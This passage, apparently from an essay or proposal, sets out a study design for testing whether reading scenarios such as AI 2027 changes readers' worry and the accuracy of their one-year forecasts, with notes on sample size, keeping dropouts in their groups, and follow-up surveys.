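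With about 700 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between any two groups. Many people would not finish a scenario as long as AI 2027, but the researchers should still count them in their original group. Comparing only those who finished would bring back the problem that interested people read more. Surveying everyone again after two or three months would show whether any change lasts.

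Researchers could also test whether scenarios make people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and new laws for the following year, and researchers could score the answers once the results were known. If a scenario made readers more worried but no better at predicting these things, it would be persuasive without being informative. Better forecasts would support Kokotajlo's claim that concrete stories help people think about the future, at least for events that can be checked within a year.
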